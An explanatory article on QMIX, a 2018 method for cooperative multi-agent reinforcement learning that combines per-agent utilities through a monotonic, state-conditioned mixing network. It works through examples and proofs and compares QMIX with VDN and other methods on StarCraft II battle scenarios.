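# QMIX: monotonic value function factorisation for cooperative multi-agent learning

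## Background: training a team whose members must act alone

QMIX is an algorithm for training a team of agents by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agents act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but each must eventually choose its actions using only what it has observed and done. During training, QMIX uses a small neural network to combine one score per agent into an estimate of the team's future reward. The network's output never falls when an agent's score rises. After training, the designers can discard this network, and the agents act separately.

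*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018, with tests on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its six authors are Tabish Rashid and Mikayel Samvelyan, who are equal first authors, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Gregory Farquhar, Jakob Foerster and, as last author, Shimon Whiteson of the University of Oxford. The same six published a longer version, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020. They added the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of battle scenarios, and PyMARL, an open-source code base for running such algorithms. They also compared QMIX with more of the other algorithms, looked further into why it outperforms its predecessor, and reviewed the literature at length.

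### One reward, many partial views

The setting is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step, each agent observes part of the environment's state, and then all the agents act simultaneously. Their combined choice, the joint action, determines the probability of each next state and the team's reward. Because a single observation may leave out relevant information from earlier steps, each agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) generally uses the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

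All of this depends on every agent receiving the same reward. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the Dec-POMDP as the shared-reward case of a broader family of games. The Dec-POMDP therefore doesn't cover agents with conflicting interests, such as auction bidders or poker players. It can include opponents only as part of the environment, as in the StarCraft battles, where the game's built-in script controls the opposing army.

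In the talk *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson (2018) gave two reasons for making agents act alone. Decentralisation can be natural, because sensors and communication links are limited, as with robots that cannot reliably reach each other by radio. It can also be artificial, when a designer with perfect communication still splits up control because there are too many joint actions to handle.

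Even tiny problems of this kind are hard to solve exactly. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, over four time steps. By Amato's count, each agent can face 15 observation histories when it chooses an action. A policy must assign an action to each history, so each agent has 2 to the power 15, or 32,768, possible policies, and the pair has more than a billion combinations. In the worst case the difficulty is roughly doubly exponential, which is worse than for the same problem with one agent, so practical methods learn good policies from experience instead of computing the best ones.

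### Q-learning, and the trouble with joint actions

QMIX builds on Q-learning, a method for a single agent. Q-learning estimates an action value Q(s, u), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action u in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct action values can take the action with the highest value, without planning ahead.

The learner starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them one experience at a time. Suppose it takes action u in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a target:

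y = r + γ max Q(s′, u′)

where the maximum runs over the actions u′ available in s′. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the learner moves its old estimate of Q(s, u) some fraction of the way towards it. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and a best next value of 10, the target is 10. An old estimate of 6 then rises to 6.4 at a learning rate of 0.1. Because the target itself contains an estimate (the term for this is bootstrapping), an error in the highest value at one state spreads to the states that lead there. To gather varied experience, the agent usually explores in an epsilon-greedy way: it takes a random action with probability epsilon and its highest-scoring action otherwise.

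A table of values is impractical for a problem as large as a video game, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network instead and trains it to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, u). Two devices keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past experience, and the learner trains on random samples from it because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. A target network, an older copy of the network that the learner updates only occasionally, supplies the values inside y, so the target stays fixed between updates. When the agent cannot observe the full state, a recurrent network takes the agent's history as input instead, carrying a summary of the past from step to step.

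In principle, a designer could apply all of this to a team by treating it as one big agent whose action is the joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with 10 actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth agent raises that to a million. Each joint action needs a value in every state, and the target takes the maximum over all of them.

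### What to learn centrally

Training often takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, where the limits agents face in deployment do not apply. The learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's history. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato traces it to the planning research that introduced the Dec-POMDP and to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has defined it formally. It requires a separate training phase, so robots that have to learn on the job, each from its own experience, cannot use it.

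This arrangement leaves open what the central learner should learn, and one option is for it to learn nothing. In independent Q-learning, which goes back to work by Tan in 1993, each agent runs Q-learning on its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A small game from the 2020 QMIX article shows the weakness of this approach. Two agents each choose A or B, once. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. While the second agent picks B one time in ten, B is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 to the first. Once the second agent has learned to pick B nine times in ten, B is worth 7.3. Because each agent's environment changes as the others learn, the guarantee that Q-learning converges for a single agent no longer holds. The replay buffer can make this worse, because much of what it stores comes from teammates' outdated behaviour. Still,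 Rashid and colleagues concede that independent Q-learning is often a surprisingly strong baseline.

Partial observation adds another difficulty, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). An agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and then credit its own actions at the time when it updates its value estimates.

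The opposite approach is to learn one value function over the full state and the joint action. This can represent any interaction between the agents, but it is hard to learn with more than a few of them, as the arithmetic above suggests. It also yields no individual policies, because the best joint action depends on information from the whole team, and an agent with only its own history cannot work it out. An algorithm called COMA gets around this by using the central value function as a critic, which guides the training of separate policies. According to Rashid and colleagues, this is wasteful because it requires fresh data from the current policies, and the critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents.

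Sunehag and colleagues found another failure in centralised learners, which they named the lazy agent problem. They give the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. One player becomes the better scorer. The other player's shots have worse results on average, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves, leaving its teammate to do the scoring.

### VDN: the joint value as a sum

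Sunehag and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a middle course in June 2017: value decomposition networks, or VDN. Each agent a has its own network, which reads that agent's history τ_a and scores each possible action u_a. The joint value, the estimated future team reward for a combination of actions, is the plain sum of these scores:

Q_tot(τ, u) = Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + Q_2(τ_2, u_2) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n)

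Here τ stands for all the agents' histories together and u for the joint action. Training is ordinary deep Q-learning applied to the sum. The learner compares Q_tot with a target built from the team reward and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network. No agent gets its own reward, so the individual scores can take any values that add up to the right total. Stricter papers call these scores utilities because a single agent's score does not estimate a return.

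Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's action, so the total is largest when every agent maximises its own term. The agents can therefore act alone and still match what Sunehag and colleagues call a "central arbiter", which picks the joint action with the highest sum. This also reduces the computation needed for training. With five agents and 10 actions each, finding the maximum in the target means checking 50 utilities instead of 100,000 joint values.

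A sum is a natural choice when the team reward is a total of separate contributions, each depending on one agent's observation and action, because the expected future reward then splits into one part per agent. But each part may still depend on what the agent's teammates do later, which its own history may not capture. VDN is therefore an approximation in most tasks, although the agents can still choose well when the summed value is somewhat wrong.

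Sunehag and colleagues tested it on seven tasks in three kinds of small two-player grid world. In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of a map and must pass each other through narrow corridors. In Fetch, they carry objects back to a drop point, ideally taking turns. Checkers tests teamwork most directly. One player earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses it 10 for a lemon, while the other earns or loses it only 1, and lemons block the path to the apples. The second player should therefore clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

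Over ten runs of 50,000 episodes, the designs that used the sum did much better than both independent learners and a fully centralised learner. They did best with additions such as shared network weights, a label telling each agent its role, or channels for passing information between the agents. Some of these additions mattered a good deal, since the plain sum without shared weights still produced a lazy agent on the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor. The results clearly favour decomposition over the two extremes within these worlds, but they involve only two players on a small grid and so provide little evidence about larger teams.

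VDN has two limits. One is that it can represent only additive values. In a sum, an agent's switch from A to B changes the total by the same amount whatever its teammate does. In the game above, the switch is worth 1 when the teammate plays A and 7 when it plays B. The closest that any sum can come, measured by squared error with all four outcomes counted equally, is this:

| Joint action | True payoff | Best additive fit |
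|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 |

The fit still ranks the right joint action first, so the agents choose correctly in a one-step game. In a longer task, bootstrapping puts 6.5 instead of 8 into the target for the previous step, so an agent deciding whether to head for this game will undervalue it.

The other limit is that the sum does not use the full state. Suppose the simulator records an enemy behind a hill, and no agent has observed the enemy yet. The team's prospects are worse, but Q_tot cannot reflect this because each term in the sum depends only on one agent's history. This is true even during training, when the full state is available. Sunehag and colleagues themselves listed non-linear ways of combining the agents' values as future work.

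### Argmax consistency

What VDN needs from the sum is narrower than the sum itself. The agents can act alone so long as their individually best actions together form a best joint action under Q_tot:

argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = ( argmax Q_1(τ_1, u_1), …, argmax Q_n(τ_n, u_n) )

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. Rashid and colleagues made this condition the starting point of QMIX. It got its usual name a year later, when Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, defined it formally as Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. They call a task factorisable if agent utilities that meet the condition exist for every combination of histories. Additive values always satisfy it, but many other values do too.

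The game with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 is one of them. No sum of the agents' utilities reproduces its payoffs, but the agents still choose the best joint action if each one's utility is higher for B than for A. The team's value only has to preserve the ranking of each agent's actions, so it can combine the utilities differently in different situations and depend on the full state. QMIX does this by replacing the sum with a learned function that never decreases when an agent's utility increases.

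## How QMIX works: the mixing network and the monotonicity constraint

QMIX keeps VDN's agent networks and its single error for the whole team, but replaces the sum with a small neural network called the mixing network. Hypernetworks take the full state as input and output the mixing network's weights. All these networks learn together from the team reward.

### One training step

In Rashid and colleagues' implementation, training alternates between playing one whole episode, such as a StarCraft battle, and updating the networks once. During play, each agent explores epsilon-greedily, using only its own utilities. The learner then adds the episode to the replay buffer and performs the update on a random batch of stored episodes.

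At each time step of a stored episode, the agent network takes the agent's current observation and previous action as input. It needs the previous action because exploring agents sometimes act at random, so the observations alone may not reveal what the agent did. A recurrent layer, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), keeps track of the history, and a final layer outputs one utility per action. The learner passes only the utility of the action each agent took to the mixing network, so a team of five supplies five numbers.

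The hypernetworks meanwhile turn the state at that time step into a set of mixing weights. With five agents and 32 hidden units, the mixing network needs 5 × 32 = 160 first-layer weights, 32 hidden biases, 32 output weights and one final bias. One hypernetwork outputs a list of 160 numbers, replaces each with its absolute value and reshapes the list into a 5 × 32 matrix. A second one produces the output weights in the same way. The biases come from separate small networks and may be negative. If q is the list of utilities and s the state, the mixing network computes:

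Q_tot = |w₂(s)| · ELU( |W₁(s)| q + b₁(s) ) + b₂(s)

Here W₁ and w₂ are the raw weights, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and the bars stand for absolute values. ELU, the exponential linear unit, acts on each hidden unit separately. It leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative input x into eˣ − 1, which approaches −1 as x decreases. The design has also been used outside video games. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses the same equations, including the absolute values, to train teams of language-model agents.

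The learner also needs a target. It finds each agent's highest-scoring action at the next time step, feeds those utilities through the target network's copy of the mixer, and adds the team reward:

y = r + γ Q_tot(τ′, u*, s′; θ⁻)

Here u* is the joint action in which each agent takes its individually best action, and θ⁻ denotes the older weights of the target network. The loss is the sum of (y − Q_tot)² over the batch. Backpropagating it through the mixing network trains the agent networks and hypernetworks end to end from a single error per time step.

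In practice, Rashid and colleagues use a refinement called double Q-learning. The current networks select the next actions and the target network evaluates them, which reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. These are the main settings for their 2020 StarCraft experiments:

| Component | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent network | GRU with 64 units, between two fully connected layers |
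| Mixing network | One hidden layer of 32 ELU units |
| Hypernetworks for the weights | One hidden layer of 64 units |
| Replay buffer | Most recent 5,000 episodes |
| Batch | 32 whole episodes, with one update after each new episode |
| Target network | New copy every 200 episodes |
| Exploration | Epsilon falls from 1.0 to 0.05 over 50,000 time steps |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |

The agents also share one set of network weights, which speeds up learning. Each agent's input includes a label identifying it, so agents can still behave differently. In the 2018 version, each hypernetwork that produced weights had only a single linear layer.

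### What the absolute values do

The absolute values enforce the monotonicity constraint, which requires that Q_tot never falls when one agent's utility rises and the others stay fixed:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

A small example with two agents, two actions and two hidden units shows the effect. Agent 1 gives action A a utility of 1 and action B a utility of 2. Agent 2 gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. Each agent acting alone will therefore choose B. Suppose that in the current state the hypernetworks produce these raw values:

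| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on agent 1's utility | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weight on agent 2's utility | −1 | 2 |
| Bias | −2 | 0 |
| Output weight | 2 | −1 |

The final bias is 0. Taking absolute values turns the three negative weights positive and leaves the bias of −2 alone. If both agents choose B, the first hidden unit receives 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 = 1 and the second receives 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. Both inputs are positive, so ELU leaves them unchanged, and Q_tot is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If both choose A, the inputs are −1 and 0.5. ELU turns the −1 into −0.63, and Q_tot is 2 × (−0.63) + 0.5, or about −0.76. The full results, with and without the absolute values, are as follows:

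| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Q_tot with absolute values | Q_tot with raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | −0.76 | −0.87 |
| A, B | 2.5 | −3.23 |
| B, A | 1 | 0.63 |
| B, B | 5 | −2.26 |

With absolute values, the best pair is B, B, which is also what the agents choose individually. With the raw weights, the best pair is B, A, but the agents still choose B, B because agent 2 scores B above A, even though a higher utility for agent 2 now lowers Q_tot. This mismatch would also harm training, because a learner that used the individually best actions in its target would use −2.26 instead of the true maximum of Q_tot, 0.63.

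Differentiating the mixing network shows why the constraint holds for any state and any utilities. *ReMIX* (2023) uses this derivative for a two-layer mixer. The derivative of Q_tot with respect to one agent's utility is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is the product of the agent's first-layer weight for that unit, the slope of the activation function at that unit, and the unit's output weight. The absolute values make both weights non-negative, and the slope of ELU is always positive, so the sum cannot be negative. The biases need no restriction because they can change the size of the slope but not its sign.

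The same derivative scales the gradient that each agent's utility receives from the team's error. In VDN the derivative is 1 for every agent, so every agent's chosen utility receives the same gradient. In the example with absolute values, when both agents play A, the derivative is about 1.24 for agent 1 and 2.74 for agent 2, so agent 2's utility receives a gradient more than twice as large. In another state, the hypernetworks could produce weights that give agent 1 the larger gradient.

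### Why the state takes its own route

QMIX feeds the state to hypernetworks, which produce the mixing network's non-negative weights. The hypernetworks' own weights can have either sign, so Q_tot can depend on the state in any way while remaining monotonic in the utilities. If the mixing network took the state as an input alongside the utilities, its non-negative weights would apply to the state too, and Q_tot could never decrease as a state feature increased. That would be a poor fit for most tasks. For example, more enemy health should lower Q_tot, and a distance can be bad both when it is too large and when it is too small.

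The final bias adds an amount to Q_tot that depends only on the state. In the example of the unseen enemy behind the hill, this bias can lower Q_tot by the same amount for every joint action.

QMIX uses the full state in training, but the agents never see it when they act, which raises the question of whether the method is sound. Much of the theory of value factorisation left the state out, even though the code relied on it. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined this gap and confirmed that QMIX's monotonicity constraint holds separately for every state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the intuition for why using the state introduces no bias. The state adds to the agents' histories without replacing them, and the agents choose their actions from their own utilities alone.

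Partial observability still limits what QMIX can represent. If an agent's best action differs between two states that it cannot tell apart from its history, its network must rank its actions the same way in both, and the mixing network cannot reverse that ranking. No policy restricted to that agent's history could act on the difference, but Q_tot will be wrong in at least one of the two states, and bootstrapping can spread the error to other value estimates.

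The choice of ELU also follows from the non-negative weights. ReLU, the more common activation function, has zero output and zero slope for any negative input. In an ordinary network, a negative weight can make a negative input positive, but in the mixing network the input tends to stay negative unless a bias raises it. If every hidden unit receives a negative input, ReLU blocks the gradient to all the agent networks, and they learn nothing from that experience. ELU has a nonzero slope for negative inputs. When both agents in the example play A, the first hidden unit receives −1, where the slope of ELU is about 0.37, so it still passes on part of the error.

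### Why the agents can choose alone

Argmax consistency follows from the monotonicity constraint by a short argument. Take any joint action and replace agent 1's utility with the highest utility agent 1 has for any action. This input to the mixing network rises or stays the same, and the others do not move, so Q_tot cannot fall. Then do the same for agent 2, and so on through the team. For two agents, the argument is:

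Q_tot(Q₁(u₁), Q₂(u₂)) ≤ Q_tot(max Q₁, Q₂(u₂)) ≤ Q_tot(max Q₁, max Q₂)

The last expression is the Q_tot of the joint action in which both agents take their individually best actions. Since the starting joint action was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher Q_tot. In the numerical example, Q_tot rises from −0.76 at (A, A) to 1 at (B, A) and then to 5 at (B, B).

The proof allows ties. If an agent's mixing weights are all zero in some state, its action doesn't affect Q_tot, so joint actions that include actions it would never choose can share the maximum. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the condition with a subset sign instead of an equals sign, meaning that the combinations of individually best actions are among the best joint actions but need not be all of them. This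 doesn't matter in practice, because the agents only need to find one best joint action.

Monotonicity is sufficient for argmax consistency but not necessary (Rashid et al., 2018). QMIX therefore cannot represent some value functions that are consistent, or the exact values of any non-monotonic task, but its guarantee of consistency holds however the weights change during training.

This guarantee makes the target practical to compute. As in VDN, the learner takes the maximum of each agent's utilities separately. It then runs the mixing network once on the results, so the work grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially. The largest team in SMAC has 27 marines facing 30 enemies. A marine can move in four directions, attack any of the 30 enemies within range, stop, or do nothing if it is dead, which makes 36 actions. Finding the maximum means comparing at most 27 ×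 36 = 972 utilities, whereas there are 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions.

The monotonicity constraint also lets designers discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks after training. The mixing network shapes the utilities while the agents learn, but mixing never changes which of an agent's actions ranks first, so a trained agent needs only its own network and history. Rashid and colleagues point out that even during training, where communication is limited, each agent could send the mixer only its utilities and receive gradients in return.

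### What the mixer adds to a sum

VDN also satisfies argmax consistency, so the case for a more complicated mixer depends on how accurate the values are. Rashid and colleagues show this with a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between two branches, and agent 2's action has no effect. On the safe branch, the team then earns 7 whatever the agents do. On the other branch, the agents play the game from the previous section, with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8. The best plan is to take this branch and have both agents play B.

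They trained both methods for 5,000 episodes in which the agents acted entirely at random. Every outcome came up often, so neither method could fail for lack of exploration. The discount factor was 0.99, which makes the true values of the branches at the first step 6.93 and 7.92. The methods learned these values:

| | Safe branch | Other branch | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
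| True value | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| VDN | 6.94 | 6.36 | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

VDN's values for the last four columns are close to the best additive fit from the previous section. Its value for B, B is too low, at 6.51, and the target for the first step uses that value. The second branch therefore looks worse than a certain 7, so VDN chooses the 7 and the team misses the reward of 8. QMIX learns a value of 8.00 for B, B and gets the higher reward.

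Independent Q-learning also ended with 7, but for a different reason. When its teammate acts at random, an agent that plays B on the second branch receives 1 or 8, an average of 4.5, so agent 1 avoided that branch. Adding a state-dependent term to VDN's sum still gave 7, as did using a linear mixer with state-dependent weights. A non-linear mixer reached 8 even though its weights did not depend on the state. The gain in this game therefore came entirely from non-linearity. The game is small and was designed to expose the weakness of a sum, so it cannot show how often the same problem arises elsewhere.

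Rashid and colleagues also compared QMIX with VDN on randomly generated one-step matrix games, which are less hand-picked. The games had two to four agents with two to four actions each. The best outcome gave a reward of 10, and the others gave random rewards below 10. Across ten runs for each size, QMIX's estimate of the highest value, which bootstrapping uses, was closer to 10 than VDN's.

Contrary to Rashid and colleagues' claim, the mixer cannot approximate every monotonic function as closely as desired, however many hidden units it has. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain why the claim fails for many activation functions. If the weights are non-negative and the activation function is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, the network can represent only convex functions. The mixer uses ELU, which is convex. *Inverse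 Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) proves the same result for mixing networks that use ReLU or ELU.

The limit matters when agents' contributions overlap. The game with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 suits the mixer because an agent's switch to B adds more when its teammate has also chosen B. In a game where the team earns 1 if at least one agent plays B and 0 otherwise, the payoffs are still monotonic because switching to B never lowers them, but the first switch adds 1 and the second adds nothing. A mixer with one hidden layer of ELU units can't represent this. Raising one agent's utility never reduces the effect of raising the other's, so the second switch must add at least as much as the first. With all four outcomes weighted equally, the closest fit is 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, the same as VDN's sum would give. The agents still choose a pair of actions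 that earns 1, but the target for the previous step includes the overestimate of 1.25.

A different choice of activation functions can remove this restriction. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotonic function at any finite set of points, provided it alternates between activation functions that level off for very low inputs and ones that level off for very high inputs. QMIX's standard mixer has one hidden layer and uses ELU throughout.

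## StarCraft results and QMIX's standing as a baseline

QMIX won in the two-step game because its mixer could represent a value that no sum of the agents' individual values can. Rashid and colleagues then tested QMIX on StarCraft II battles to see whether the mixer also helps larger teams in a task not designed to expose this weakness of sums.

### One agent per unit

In a full game of StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, builds an army and commands it. The tests include only the fighting. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the scripted enemy army attacks as soon as the battle starts.

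In SMAC, an agent observes only what lies within a radius of nine around its unit. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in that range. If a teammate is out of view, the agent cannot tell whether it is dead or just far away. Units can attack only within a radius of six, so an agent often has to move closer to an enemy it already sees. The designers also switched off the units' automatic return fire, so agents have to learn to shoot back.

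During training, the team earns reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. The published measure is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out, with exploration switched off. Winning takes tactics that human players also practise, such as focusing fire on one enemy without wasting shots on a unit that is about to die. Another is kiting, in which a unit makes its enemies chase it while staying far enough away to take little damage.

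### Six maps in 2018

For the 2018 article, Rashid and colleagues used six maps with identical armies on both sides. Three maps had only marines. The other three mixed stalkers, which shoot from a distance, with zealots, which fight at close range, and one of these maps added a colossus. The researchers trained QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning 20 times each. For reference, they ran a hand-written rule that has access to the whole map and makes each unit attack the nearest enemy.

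Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently on any map. VDN did about as well as QMIX when each side had eight marines, but the hand-written rule also won nearly every battle on that map. The gap between VDN and QMIX was largest on the two biggest maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than the rule.

QMIX and VDN also learned different tactics. With two stalkers and three zealots on each side, QMIX's zealots blocked the enemy zealots, which are especially effective against stalkers, while its stalkers fired from safety. VDN's team ran to the left and then attacked whatever came into range, regardless of positions or match-ups.

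### Fourteen scenarios in 2020

SMAC replaced these maps with 14 scenarios, many against a larger army, and raised the script's difficulty from medium to very difficult. Rashid and colleagues trained each method five times per scenario, pausing training every 10,000 time steps to play 32 test battles. The table shows win rates in per cent: the final median for each learning method, and the mean for a hand-written rule that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy.

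| Scenario (team against enemy) | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc (2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler) | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z (2 stalkers, 3 zealots a side) | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z (3 stalkers, 5 zealots a side) | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z (the same plus 1 colossus a side) | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
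| 10m_vs_11m (10 marines against 11) | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg (2 colossi against 64 zerglings) | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane (20 zerglings, 4 banelings a side) | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 marines against 6) | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z (3 stalkers against 5 zealots) | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (the enemy has 1 more zealot) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
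| 6h_vs_8z (6 hydralisks against 8 zealots) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m (27 marines against 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 (10 mixed units against 12) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor (6 zealots against 24 zerglings) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the 14 scenarios, QMIX wins about 65% of its battles, VDN 53%, independent Q-learning 31% and COMA 17.5%. COMA does slightly worse than the hand-written rule. The learners' figures are slightly inflated because they use the best median from the roughly 25 tests in the last 250,000 steps. Small gaps mean little, since each test has 32 battles and a single battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points.

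Summed across the 14 maps, QMIX leads VDN by 166 points, of which 154 come from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. On the other eleven, QMIX averages 67% and VDN 66%. The 2018 pattern, in which the difference showed mainly with mixed armies, is also weaker here, since MMM2 has mixed units but the other two maps give the team only one type. On 3s5z and 1c3s5z, VDN now trails QMIX by 13 and 6 points and comfortably beats the rule. The two studies differ in enemy difficulty and other settings, so it is hard to know why the gap narrowed.

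QMIX also did worse than other methods on some maps. On bane_vs_bane it won 85% of battles, against 94% for VDN and 99% for independent Q-learning. Independent Q-learning found a winning strategy easily there, while the other methods' results varied widely between runs. On 3s_vs_5z, QMIX finished four points behind VDN, a difference of about one battle per test. On three of the hardest maps, no method won more than 3% of battles, and Rashid and colleagues suspected that the agents did not explore well enough.

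The QMIX paper tested QTRAN, which can represent more value functions than QMIX, on only three scenarios. QTRAN did poorly on 3s5z and took far longer than VDN and QMIX on 2s3z, so the paper left it out of the full comparison.

### What the mixer contributes

QMIX differs from VDN in several ways at once. To separate them, Rashid and colleagues built in-between versions, an approach called ablation:

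| Version | How it combines the agent utilities |
|---|---|
| VDN-S | A plain sum, plus a term that depends on the state |
| QMIX-NS | A non-linear mixer whose weights do not depend on the state |
| QMIX-Lin | A single linear layer whose weights depend on the state |
| QMIX-2Lin (2020 only) | Two linear layers whose weights depend on the state, with no activation function between them |

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues tested the first three ablations on three maps. On the map with three marines on each side, non-linear mixing made little difference. On the two maps with mixed unit types, the full QMIX did best, and they concluded that good performance there required both the state and non-linear mixing.

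The 2020 experiments changed that explanation. Rashid and colleagues chose three maps on which QMIX clearly outperformed VDN: 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. VDN-S improved on VDN but stayed below QMIX, so a state-dependent bias explained part of the lead. QMIX-NS, which kept that bias in this round, beat VDN-S on the two harder maps but did very badly on 3s5z, which surprised the researchers because QMIX-NS can represent everything VDN-S can. QMIX-Lin matched QMIX on 3s5z but fell behind on the other two maps, so non-linearity still seemed to help there.

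Plots of the functions that the trained mixers computed were close to straight lines. On 2c_vs_64zg, the function curved noticeably only near the end of a 53-step battle. On 3s5z, it was almost linear throughout. If QMIX was mostly computing a weighted sum, QMIX-Lin should have been able to do the same.

QMIX-2Lin showed that a second layer helps the mixer learn even when it doesn't expand the range of functions the mixer can represent. Two consecutive linear layers represent the same functions as one, because their weights multiply out to a single set. Yet QMIX-2Lin recovered most of QMIX's advantage, with QMIX slightly ahead on 2c_vs_64zg. In a separate regression test with random, fixed utilities and targets for four agents, QMIX and QMIX-2Lin both reduced the error faster than QMIX-Lin.

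A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one weight v multiplies an agent's utility, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is g, and the learning rate is η. Plain gradient descent changes v by −ηg. Now write v as a product ab, one factor per layer. The same step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, so to a first approximation:

change in v ≈ −ηg(a² + b²)

When a = b = 2, v moves about eight times as far as a single weight would. When a and b are small, it moves less than a single weight would. QMIX's optimiser, RMSprop, also rescales the steps, so the calculation only illustrates how an extra layer can change the speed of learning.

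The 2020 article accordingly attributes QMIX's lead over VDN to the mixer's state-dependent bias, state-dependent weights and two layers. In the two-step game, by contrast, only a non-linear mixer earned the reward of 8. When Rashid and colleagues replaced ELU with tanh, a more strongly curved activation function, the mixing became less linear, but the agents learned at best slightly faster in some runs. The three maps used for the ablations account for 118 of the 166 points between QMIX and VDN, so the explanation covers most of the lead, but not the 49 points QMIX gained on 27m_vs_30m, where they ran no ablation.

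Network size does not explain QMIX's advantage either. Larger agent networks improved VDN, especially an extra layer on MMM2, but VDN still performed worse than QMIX with smaller networks. Rebuilding COMA's critic to resemble QMIX's network barely changed its results. Memory mattered on some maps. Without the recurrent layer, QMIX did as well as before on 3s5z but much worse on 3s_vs_5z, where three stalkers have to kite the zealots for at least 100 time steps.

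### How QMIX became the standard comparison

The SMAC benchmark and the PyMARL code did much to spread QMIX. SMAC gave researchers fixed maps and common rules for reporting win rates. PyMARL supplied working versions of QMIX, VDN, QTRAN, COMA and independent Q-learning, so researchers could compare a new method with QMIX without having to implement QMIX themselves. *MARLlib* (2022), which describes a similar library, lists EPyMARL and PyMARL2 as extensions of PyMARL. PyMARL2 came with a retuned QMIX.

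Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison beyond StarCraft in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They argued that the field lacked common tasks and criteria, and compared independent learning, value decomposition and policy-gradient methods with a central critic. Their code, EPyMARL, has nine algorithms and adds three families of tasks to SMAC. They also released two environments with sparse rewards, which give agents little feedback on the way to a goal, whereas SMAC by default rewards agents for every hit.

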